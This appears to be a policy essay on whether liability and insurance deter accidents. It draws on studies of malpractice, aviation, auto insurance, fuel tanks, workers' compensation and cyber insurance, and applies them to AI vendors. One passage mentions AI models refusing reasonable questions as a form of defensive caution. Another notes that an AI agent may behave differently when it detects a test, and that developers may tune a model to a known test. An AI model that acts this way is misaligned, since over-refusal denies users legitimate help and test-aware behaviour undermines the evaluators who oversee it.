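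Joint and several liability lets a patient collect the full damages from any one of the liable defendants. Limiting it reduces what defendants pay in total, so a systematic review treats the drop in obstetric complications after such limits as evidence against deterrence. But the drop fits deterrence quite well if patients had mostly been collecting from the hospital, because the limits make a careless obstetrician pay their own share instead of leaving it to a richer defendant.

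Later research has supported the result for joint liability better than the result for damage caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that limits on joint liability improved obstetric care, three of no effect, and none of harm. Most studies of damage caps and births found little effect on infant deaths or other complications. The main problem for all of this research is that states often passed several reforms together, so a study that includes only some of them may attribute the effect of one reform to another.

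In the pharmacy case, a patient who could collect everything from a wealthy developer might not sue the pharmacy, and the pharmacist would have less reason to read the label. Making each company pay only its share would restore that reason. But the patient would not be fully compensated whenever the company most at fault had no money, which is a bigger risk with AI start-ups than with insured obstetricians.

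### Defensive medicine and patients who could not sue

Doctors who fear being sued for missing something may order tests and treatments that waste money and do the patient little or no good. They may also avoid risky procedures and difficult patients, which can deprive people of care they need. Researchers call both reactions defensive medicine.

The usual evidence for defensive medicine is that doctors treat less after a liability reform and patients do no worse. For example, Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a study in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after caps on damages, with no increase in hospital admissions that antibiotics could have prevented. The use of tests and scans, the best-known form of defensive medicine, does not change consistently after caps.

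Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a setting with a much larger change in liability. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but their families could. Both groups could sue over treatment at civilian hospitals. When the military closed a base hospital, active-duty patients who had to switch to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, while their families already had it. Frakes and Gruber could therefore compare the two groups to separate the effect of that right from other differences between military and civilian care.

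*Defensive Medicine* (2019) reports "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said that much of the reduction seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

This comes closest to testing the absence of liability, since most studies compare more liability with less, but it has limits. Soldiers are mostly young and healthy, so careless treatment may take longer to show up in their death rates. The same military doctors also treated families who could sue, so they may have been careful with everyone. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't always lead to more treatment. In a later study of births in the same system, also covered by Courtemanche and Garuccio, immunity was associated with more cesarean sections.

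The government, not the individual doctor, defends such claims in court, so doctors protecting their own savings cannot explain the 5%. Courtemanche and Garuccio list stress, lost time and damage to reputation as other ways being sued can harm a doctor.

An AI company's version of defensive medicine would be a model that refuses reasonable questions, or a dosing assistant that sends every prescription to a human for review. Ramakrishnan worried about the refusals when he defended negligence liability. Competition should limit the problem more in AI than in medicine, because a vendor whose assistant refuses too often loses customers, while a hospital usually earns a fee for an unnecessary scan. But competition would not help much if every vendor received the same legal advice.

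### Old aircraft and careful pilots

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protected manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. The law could have increased or reduced accidents, because it gave manufacturers less reason to prevent them but gave owners, who could no longer recover money from the manufacturer, more reason to avoid a crash.

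Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared aircraft older and younger than 18 years, before and after the law that ended manufacturers' liability for the older ones. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the end of liability was associated with a statistically significant reduction of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. A reduction of that size would lower a 1% annual chance of an accident to about 0.86%. The reduction in accidents seems to have come from pilots and owners flying somewhat less, avoiding night flights and taking more precautions.

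Old aircraft provide an unusually clean test of how losing the right to sue affects users' behavior. A manufacturer cannot redesign an airplane it sold two decades earlier, so any change in accidents should come from the people who own and fly it. However, owners may have retired their worst aircraft when they lost the right to sue, which would make the remaining fleet look safer even if nobody flew more carefully.

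For the same reason, we cannot infer from the study whether manufacturers became less careful with new designs. The study suggests that when an accident depends heavily on the user, compensation from the manufacturer can make the user less careful, but it does not show that product liability makes flying more dangerous overall.

### No-fault rules and compulsory car insurance

Starting in the 1970s, some American states adopted no-fault rules for car accidents. Under these rules, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the law limits the right to sue the other driver. Many states also made liability insurance compulsory. Both changes reduce what a careless driver can expect to lose.

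*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. It estimates that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. It also finds that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, as moral hazard would predict. Because drivers may buy insurance in response to dangerous roads, the paper relies on changes in coverage caused by insurance laws.

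That approach works only if the laws affected deaths solely through insurance and liability. A state rewriting its insurance law might also have been changing its speed limits or its policing of drunk drivers. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same research, puts the increase under no-fault rules at about 10%.

Other researchers disagree about whether restricting lawsuits over car accidents increases traffic deaths. Engstrom counts nearly a dozen studies, some of which found a marked increase in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec abolished most of these lawsuits. Others, using American data and increasingly sophisticated methods, found no increase. *On the road again*, a later study using data from 1982 to 2006, supports the moral hazard finding. It found more traffic deaths in states after they raised the minimum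 amount of insurance that drivers must buy.

Car insurers have more claims data than almost any other insurers, and they charge more to drivers who have had accidents. If insurance still leads to more deaths, then even well-informed pricing does not fully restore the incentive to take care. An AI insurer with only a handful of claims should expect its pricing to restore less of that incentive. However, drivers have a strong reason to be careful with or without insurance because they risk their own lives in a crash, so the estimates may understate moral hazard in a company that endangers only other people.

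### Accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd compared deaths from accidents other than car crashes across states that passed different tort reforms between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the reforms together prevented 24,000 deaths, or about 1,200 a year. Caps on noneconomic damages, limits on product liability and a stricter standard of proof for punitive damages were each associated with fewer deaths, while letting courts subtract payments from a victim's own insurance from an award was associated with more deaths.

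They suggest that liability makes medicines, safety equipment and medical care more expensive, so people buy less of them. They also suggest that people take more care when they expect less compensation. A larger supply of doctors could also be part of the explanation. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages increased that supply in at least some states.

The single figure of 24,000 makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. Accidental deaths include falls, drownings and poisonings, many of which involve no one worth suing, so it is unclear how a rule about punitive damages would have prevented them. Deaths may also have fallen in states that passed reforms because those states were growing richer or building better emergency services. In another study by Shepherd, which the systematic review includes, caps on total damages were associated with more accidental deaths,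 while caps on noneconomic damages alone were associated with fewer. Still, the research raises the possibility that liability could make one product safer but cause deaths elsewhere by raising the price of useful products, such as AI systems that catch prescribing errors. Studies of a single hospital or product cannot detect this effect.

### What liability does to new products

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied how liability affects innovation in medical devices, and their results depend on who faces the lawsuits.

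Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of the doctors and hospitals that use them. Patenting fell by about 14% under caps on noneconomic damages, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. They infer that doctors who fear lawsuits are keen to buy technology that protects them, and that this demand usually outweighs the discouraging effect of liability on innovation. Patent counts do not show whether the missing devices would have made anyone safer. The finding does suggest that liability could influence an AI vendor even if nobody sues it, because a pharmacy worried about its own malpractice claims will look for an assistant that checks doses.

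Liability can reduce innovation when the suppliers of a component face the lawsuits. US makers of polymers used in medical implants faced a sudden increase in liability risk around 1990. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants then fell sharply compared with similar technologies, while the suppliers' own polymer patents showed no significant change. The suppliers could reduce their risk without inventing a safer polymer by no longer selling to implant makers. The comparison depends on the other technologies showing how implants would otherwise have developed, but implants may have been losing favor with doctors and patients for the same reasons that led to the lawsuits.

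The developer behind the pharmacy's assistant is in a similar position. If courts follow the ruling that let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, a developer might refuse to sell to medical vendors at all. But health care is probably a more valuable market to AI developers than implants were to chemical companies, so AI developers would lose more by leaving it.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on product makers. It combines data on lawsuits against leading device companies with records of their new products. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other companies that made the same type of device introduced fewer new products. Their patenting did not slow, and companies that made other types of devices were unaffected. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices.

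A defective device can lead to both lawsuits and lost customers, so it is hard to tell which made companies cautious. To separate the two, Galasso and Luo used two regulatory changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to any one company's product. One changed how much the public could learn about injuries from devices, and the other changed when federal law blocks claims under state law. The main result held in both cases. The first change also matters for AI, because better reporting of AI injuries could make liability more effective without any change in tort law.

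### The Polinsky and Shavell debate

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for many widely sold products, liability is not worth its cost. A company that sells a dangerous product loses customers, and regulators can fine it or order a recall. If those pressures already make the product about as safe as it should be, the threat of a lawsuit adds little. Liability can also raise the price of a risky product, so that people buy less of it, and it compensates victims. But health and other insurance already covers many victims' losses, and moving one dollar to a victim through the courts takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. At that rate, the $500,000 settlement in the pharmacy case would involve more than $500,000 in legal expenses.

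The argument concerns how much deterrence liability can add to what customers and regulators already provide. It is consistent with Shavell's own models, which predict that liability deters.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence falls far short of showing that liability adds nothing to safety. A study that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one, which is a fair criticism of much of the malpractice research. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that their opponents leave out some of the benefits of tort law. They have long argued that one of these is the power to hold the wrongdoer to account, which an injured person does not get from a health insurer's payment. Polinsky and Shavell defended their skepticism in a further reply.

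The effects of liability, the market and regulation are harder to separate than the debate suggests. Customers and regulators can respond to a dangerous product only if they know about the danger, and they sometimes learn of it from a lawsuit, such as the Raines' suit against OpenAI. In a statistical study, safety improvements that follow from such publicity could look like effects of the market or regulation.

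Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for products where market forces and regulation are weak, and much of AI seems to fall within it. American law requires AI developers to do few safety tests, and someone harmed by another person's chatbot is not a customer who can stop buying it. A dosing assistant that regulators examined as a medical device and hospitals tested before buying would be closer to the products for which Polinsky and Shavell consider liability wasteful. By their reasoning, the case for liability is strongest where no regulator checks for the harm and the people harmed are not customers.

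### Which findings could apply to AI vendors

Whether these results apply to AI depends first on who controls the risk. The aviation study is a poor guide to a dosing assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can correct an error for every pharmacy at once. Removing the vendor's liability would weaken the incentive of the party best able to fix the error. The study is a better guide to a model that anyone can download and the developer can no longer change. Even then, a pharmacy that loses its claim against the developer might not take much more care unless patients can sue it, because it is protecting only its money, whereas a pilot who takes more care after losing the right to sue is protecting his own life.

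Harm from AI is harder to detect than a plane crash or a traffic death, which officials investigate and count. In this respect it is more like hospital injuries, for which the evidence that liability deters negligence is weaker, perhaps because so few victims sue. Families can use a chatbot's written conversations as evidence in court, so liability is more likely to influence how a company designs a chatbot for teenagers than how it tests a tool that the people affected never see.

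Claims may also arrive too late to influence AI models, which companies replace within months. Hospital safety declined only gradually after caps on damages, in an industry where the same hospitals and procedures last for decades. A study done soon after a new AI liability law passed could easily find no effect, and the data would not show whether companies had not yet reacted or the law did nothing.

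The findings of Frakes and Jena, and of Galasso and Luo on doctors' liability, seem the most likely to apply to AI, because neither depends on a vendor being sued first. A vendor can learn from a clear standard what it must do, and a worried customer can demand a safer product before anyone is hurt. The evidence on component suppliers probably applies too, as a warning about how a developer might respond to liability for other companies' products.

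Better evidence on AI may come from deployers such as pharmacies and hospitals, which are easier to compare than developers because they are subject to their own state's courts. If one state made them liable for their AI tools' errors and a neighboring state did not, researchers could compare the number of wrong doses in each. Europe will offer another comparison because the new Product Liability Directive does not cover products placed on the market before December 2026. Researchers could use this cutoff as they used the 18-year one for aircraft, although a vendor that updates its software every few weeks may soon have no products from before the cutoff.

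## Studies and case histories of insurers reducing accidents

In 1995, Michigan changed how owners of underground fuel tanks paid for insurance but left their liability unchanged, which lets researchers measure the effect of premiums separately from the effect of liability.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

Most of these tanks belong to gas stations. Older ones were made of bare steel, which corrodes, and a leak can reach drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it, financed mostly by a gasoline tax. Owners typically paid a flat fee of about $100 per tank a year, regardless of the tank's age.

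By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) shows that private premiums depended strongly on a tank's age and construction. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A gas station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early could save about $3,300 in premiums with private insurance, but nothing under a public fund. Spending the money a year sooner would cost the station roughly $2,700.

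The researchers used state records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after the change:

| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | Public fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | Public fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

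Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks became stricter. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

Michigan also started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.50 in the later period. On that assumption, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

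About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. At these sites, the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois and stayed the same in Michigan. The other half came from which sites closed. The two states lost almost the same proportion of sites, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more. Some owners were only acting early, since federal rules would have forced them to upgrade or close by the end of 1998.

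Privately insured owners had a reason to hide leaks, because a past leak raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, since the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the soil whenever an owner removed a tank. A bigger weakness is that only Michigan switched, so anything else that changed there around 1995 could have contributed to the result. Owners may also have hurried to report old leaks while the public fund was still paying, which would make the earlier period look worse than it was. Nine other states have since closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues want researchers to repeat the comparison there.

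The study supports Shavell's prediction that risk-based premiums lead to more care than flat ones. Because it compares two kinds of insurance with each other, it can't show whether insured stations are safer than uninsured ones, which is the question Abraham and Schwarcz ask.

### Drillers who could not pay

From 2001, Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies caused substantially less environmental harm afterwards. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' did not change. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry.

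This is what we would expect if small drillers had been judgment-proof. Large drillers already stood to lose their own money, so insurance gave them no new reason to be careful. It is hard to argue that insurers were only limiting moral hazard they had created, because the small drillers had less insurance before the law and behaved worse. A similar rule for AI would probably have the most effect on vendors with few assets, such as the pharmacy's vendor with its $400,000, and would put some of them out of business.

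A government could instead fine careless companies or order them to take precautions. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small companies escape fines by declaring bankruptcy and ignore orders that regulators do not enforce. Enforcement was also a problem for the public tank funds, which could sometimes refuse to pay owners who had broken the federal standards. A federal official told the Michigan researchers that the funds did not always refuse, because doing so could leave leaked fuel in the ground. A private insurer can avoid this dilemma by inspecting the tank before selling the policy.

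### Workers' compensation

Nearly every American state requires employers to insure their workers against injuries on the job. The insurance pays whether or not anyone was careless, and in return workers generally cannot sue their employer. Generous benefits could make workers less careful, but they also raise premiums, especially for employers whose workers are often hurt.

Michael Moore and Viscusi (1989) examined which effect was stronger. They combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work, and related the risk of death to the benefits available to each worker. Deaths are a good measure here because employers can hardly conceal them. They estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

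The estimate compares people under different benefit rules at a single point in time, and states with generous benefits may also have had stronger unions or stricter inspectors. No state had abolished the program, so the estimate is also an extrapolation. The 20% figure combines the effects of liability and insurance, since workers' compensation makes employers pay for accidents that were not their fault.

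Later research casts some doubt on the result. *Modern US Workers Compensation and Work-Related Injury* (Huetvaughn and Benzarti) studied nine types of state reform that made benefits more or less generous. It found no evidence that injuries changed, and concluded that workers do not become noticeably less careful when benefits rise. But injuries should have fallen if higher benefits had led employers to invest in safety. Both effects may be small, or they may cancel out. The reforms were also much smaller changes than abolishing the program.

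Other studies look at experience rating, which raises or lowers an employer's premium according to its own past claims. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used data from the California bureau that calculates these ratings to compare employers that had just qualified for a rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industry. Claims fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in the first year, and the effect lasted the three years of the study.

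They also studied employers whose rating went from better than average to worse than average. By the third year, claims had fallen by 8% more at these employers than at other rated ones, and by 15% more in construction. An employer's rating usually worsens after an exceptionally bad year, and its claims would tend to fall afterwards even if it did nothing. To reduce this problem, the researchers began their comparison a year after the bad year, when claims had already dropped sharply but the new rating had not yet taken effect.

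### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

An employer can also lower its rating by persuading injured workers not to claim. Mansfield (2012) notes that many studies cannot distinguish a real reduction in injuries from better management of claims, such as keeping an injured worker on the payroll.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) reports that about half of workers in British Columbia who lost time to a work injury did not report it to the compensation board. Employers had pressured or induced workers not to claim in 4% to 13% of cases, and the institute's *What research can do* says the lower end is more likely. Most of the workers who did not report had other reasons, such as not knowing they were entitled to anything. If experience rating caused employers in California to suppress 13% of claims, that would explain most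 of the 17% drop there, but suppressing 4% would explain less than a quarter of it.

In some Canadian studies, the drop in claims looks more like claims management than improved safety. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, 2006) found that a British Columbia program reduced minor claims, which are the easiest to hide, but not most costs. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 Ontario firms. Several kinds of claim fell after the province strengthened experience rating in 2004. However, the pattern across periods and types of claim suggested that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

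Reviews of the research on experience rating are cautiously positive. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found "moderate evidence" that stronger experience rating goes with fewer and less severe injuries. An earlier review, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), reached a similar view of experience rating. It also found strong evidence that employers have fewer injuries after a regulator actually penalizes them, so penalties have better support than experience rating.

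Claims against AI vendors could be easier to suppress, because a patient may not know that software was involved. If the vendor's premium depended on its past claims, the vendor would have a reason to keep its name out of the pharmacy's incident reports.

Insurers may also ignore a small customer's claims unless the law requires otherwise. Neuhauser (2012) found that one $10,000 claim raised a small Californian employer's premium by about 15.6% if the employer was experience-rated, but only 0.5% if it was not. On a $20,000 premium, those increases are $3,120 and $100. Neuhauser estimated that extending experience rating to small employers without it would reduce their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, though WorkCompCentral gives a lower figure of 6% to 9% from a related RAND study.

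Employers must also notice the incentive for it to work. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?*, a Dutch study, found that experience rating had no significant effect on whether employers adapted jobs for staff on long-term sick leave. One explanation it considers is that employers did not know what a disability claim would cost them. It cites earlier research in which new disability claims fell by 15% in the year after employers' premiums rose, perhaps because employers first learned of experience rating from the higher bill.

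### Testing electrical products

Premiums are only one way for insurers to prevent accidents. In the 1890s, electricity was a new cause of fires, and insurers paid for much of the damage. In 1894 they backed a laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products. Its head was William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring at the city's 1893 World's Fair.

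Testing a type of wire once cost much less than having every insurer examine it in every building. All the insurers gained if the testing prevented fires, so it made sense for them to share the cost. It would likewise make sense for an insurer covering 60 pharmacies that use the same dosing assistant to test it once and spread the cost across them.

The laboratory was only one of the reasons buildings became safer. Engineers, electrical companies and insurers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897. Cities then wrote the code into law, and their inspectors enforced it. Manufacturers had to redesign products that failed, and inventors developed better fuses and circuit breakers. Electricity also spread so quickly that researchers cannot tell from the number of fires how many the laboratory prevented.

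Trout and colleagues regard Underwriters Laboratories as a model for AI standards. The comparison works best for simple, repeatable failures. A type of wire that overheats in the laboratory will overheat in a house, but an AI agent may behave differently when it detects a test. Underwriters Laboratories also came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. It therefore has one of AIUC's conflicts of interest, though it does not sell insurance for those products.

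### Crash ratings

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Since 1995 it has crashed new cars into barriers and rated them from good to poor. The ratings influence manufacturers mainly through car buyers, because a manufacturer whose car is rated poor may lose sales even if no insurer changes its premiums.

The institute's own analysis of real accidents found that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. More careful people may choose safer cars, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Insurers were also not solely responsible for better designs. The federal government had been publishing its own crash test results since 1979, and it made airbags compulsory in the late 1990s.

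The best evidence that the institute influenced manufacturers is their response to one crash test. In 2012 the institute began testing cars by crashing the driver's-side front corner into a barrier. Only three of the first eleven cars were rated acceptable or better, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did as well on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had improved mainly the side that was rated, so the institute added a passenger-side test.

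Trout and colleagues want insurers to support a similar body for AI agents. It could publish results that a pharmacy would understand and could use to choose a safer assistant, even if the pharmacy's premium stayed the same. But AI developers can adjust a model to a known test far more quickly than a carmaker can redesign a car, so the body would have to change its tests regularly or keep some secret.

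### Anesthesia claims

In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which malpractice insurers let volunteer anesthesiologists read their files on closed cases to find out what had gone wrong. A single hospital would have too few disasters for its staff to notice a pattern, but the insurers together had files on hundreds.

Many patients had stopped getting enough oxygen without anyone noticing in time. Tinker and colleagues (1989) reported that the reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. The two most useful devices were the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society added both to its standards, and some insurers reduced premiums for doctors who used them.

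The sequence of events suggests that the project played a smaller role than Trout and colleagues claim when they say it "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities." Harvard's hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, partly because anesthesia claims were costing their insurer, CRICO, so much, and the society adopted national standards in 1986. The project published its main findings on monitoring after both sets of standards were adopted, though those findings probably helped persuade doctors to accept the newer devices.

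Researchers also disagree about how much the devices helped. Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Doctors with the device detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths. Very few patients die from anesthesia, so even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit. Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of the project's own claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since the 1970s, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two devices. Better drugs and training probably contributed.

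Researchers disagree even about how much safer anesthesia has become. The Institute of Medicine wrote in 1999 that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse (2002) put the more recent rate at about 1 in 13,000. The estimates differ partly because doctors disagree about which deaths to attribute to anesthesia.

Insurers supplied the data and some of the financial pressure, while the profession interpreted the data and set the standard. Insurers of dosing assistants could contribute in the same way by letting pharmacists and engineers read their files. AI companies would probably resist, as Character.AI did when it treated Sewell Setzer's final messages as trade secrets.

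### Corporate executives and police

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that directors' and officers' insurers did little to prevent misconduct, even though their policies are large and a single lawsuit can be very expensive. Underwriters considered how a company was run when they set its premium, but after selling the policy they rarely monitored the company or required it to change. An insurer that interfered could easily lose the customer to a rival that didn't.

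The premium was also a weak incentive, because it was a small expense for a large company and the executives did not pay it themselves. Anthropic's rising costs for this insurance may therefore influence its executives less than their personal exposure to lawsuits would suggest.

Insurers have been much more active with the police. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) describes insurers that write model policies on the use of force, pay for training and threaten to withdraw cover from badly run departments. Maywood, a small city in California, disbanded its police force in 2010 after losing its insurance, and the county sheriff took over. The threat to withdraw cover works because small cities usually cannot afford to go without insurance. Large cities tend to insure themselves, as OpenAI has considered doing, so outside insurers have much less influence over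 the biggest departments.

Rappaport's evidence shows that insurers changed what some police departments did, but it doesn't show how many injuries this prevented. An insurer has little reason to care about misconduct that seldom leads to a payment. For example, if officers repeatedly stop people without good reason but do not hurt them, the insurer may never receive a claim.

Abraham and Schwarcz have collected examples of insurers doing worse than this. Trout summarizes the failures that they and other skeptics describe: some insurers underpriced policies to win customers, and some encouraged policyholders to hide information or complete "box-checking exercises" to avoid liability. In the pharmacy case, an insurer might tell the vendor to display a warning that pharmacists must verify every dose. The warning would help the vendor blame the pharmacist in court, but a busy pharmacist might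 soon stop reading it.

### Whether AI products meet the same conditions

The fuel tank insurers covered a common accident, since Michigan would have had about 1,700 leaks a year at the rate of the early 1990s. Dosing errors could become frequent enough for an insurer with many customers to learn from them. Deaths linked to chatbots have led to only dozens of lawsuits, and catastrophic AI accidents have led to none. For these harms, insurers would have to rely on tests and expert judgment, as they did with crash ratings.

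Insurers also need to share what they learn, as they did in anesthesia. Trout and colleagues propose a common database of AI incidents and a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers usually guard their claims data because it helps them set better prices than their rivals. They may lose less by sharing AI claims data because it becomes outdated quickly.

Precautions must be easy to verify. An inspector can confirm that a tank has two walls, and that is unlikely to change within a year. The vendor's dose check is nearly as easy to verify if the software records every prescription it holds back. But underwriters may now be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing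 autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Steel corrodes the same way from decade to decade. AI models change quickly, but some precautions can stay useful after the model is replaced. A pulse oximeter is useful whichever anesthetic the doctor chooses, and a rule that a second person must approve a tenfold dose works with any dosing software. Insurers are therefore likely to do better by basing premiums on the safeguards around a model than by trying to predict each new version's errors.

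The fuel station owners, small drillers and employers in these studies had to buy insurance, which kept the riskiest companies from going without it. When insurance is optional, an insurer that charges careless companies more may lose them as customers. But requiring insurance is not enough to reduce accidents, since compulsory car insurance seems to have increased traffic deaths. American law generally does not require AI vendors to carry liability insurance, so for now customers such as the pharmacy would have to require it.

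## Cyber insurance: evidence from the closest market

American companies generally do not have to buy cyber insurance either, though some customers' contracts require it. Insurers have sold it since the 1990s, and its record is the closest available guide to how AI insurance might develop.

### What cyber and AI have in common

Cyber insurers also have to price the risks of software that changes faster than they can collect claims data. American companies have not had to report most cyber incidents other than breaches of personal data, so insurers started with very little data. The law has never settled how much security is reasonable.

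Cyber insurers face accumulation risk too, because most businesses rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout reports that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. That was at most about a tenth of a year's cyber premiums worldwide, and prices hardly changed.

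The main difference is that criminals cause most cyber losses, and they respond to insurance. A ransomware gang, which locks a company's files and demands payment to unlock them, may prefer an insured victim because it can pay more. Some gangs have searched their victims' files for the insurance policy before naming a price. A dosing assistant that misreads a decimal point is not responding to its vendor's insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, accept that accidental AI failures could in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they doubt this will help much while the models keep changing.

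### From questionnaires to NotPetya

In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Customers began to sue, and insurers sold policies to cover the lawsuits. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about precautions such as encryption. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for those precautions, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

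Many property and general liability policies provided silent cover for cyberattacks, meaning they neither explicitly included nor excluded them. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses, and to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Insurers are now excluding AI before it has caused any loss on that scale.

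Trout treats 2017 as evidence that insurers can price cyber catastrophes. NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the American cyber loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) was only 32.4% that year, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. But *Best's Market Segment Report*, from the insurance rating agency AM Best, implies that American cyber premiums were only about $2.4 billion even in 2019. If American cyber policies had paid those losses, the loss ratio would have been well over 100%. Much of the loss fell on other policies, such as Merck's, whose insurers had charged nothing for the risk.

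### The ransomware losses

Ransomware claims began to rise sharply around 2019. *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* (Banham, 2023) puts the American loss ratio for 2020 at 73%. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

| Year | American loss ratio | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32% | Prices stay steady until 2019 |
| 2020 | 73% | Prices begin to rise quickly |
| 2021 | Still high | Total premiums reach about $4.8 billion |
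| 2022 | Below 53% | Total rises 50% to $7.2 billion |
| 2024 | Below 53% | Prices begin to fall, and the total slips to $7.1 billion |
| 2025 | 53% | Prices keep falling, but the total rises to $7.5 billion |

The figures come from several sources, so small differences between years mean little. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, shows that total premiums fell for the first time in 2024. Premiums rose in 2025 mostly because one insurer moved foreign business to an American company, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026).

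AM Best credits the recovery in 2022 to higher prices, stricter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks. Munich Re's *The impact of re-underwriting cyber* (2024) leaves open how much each contributed. Higher prices could account for almost all of the recovery. Charging the same customers 50% more, with no change in claims, would have cut a loss ratio of 73% to 49%. Some of the extra premium came from new customers, but prices had also been rising for more than a year. Insurers were charging less in 2025, so that year's higher loss ratio does not show that security became worse.

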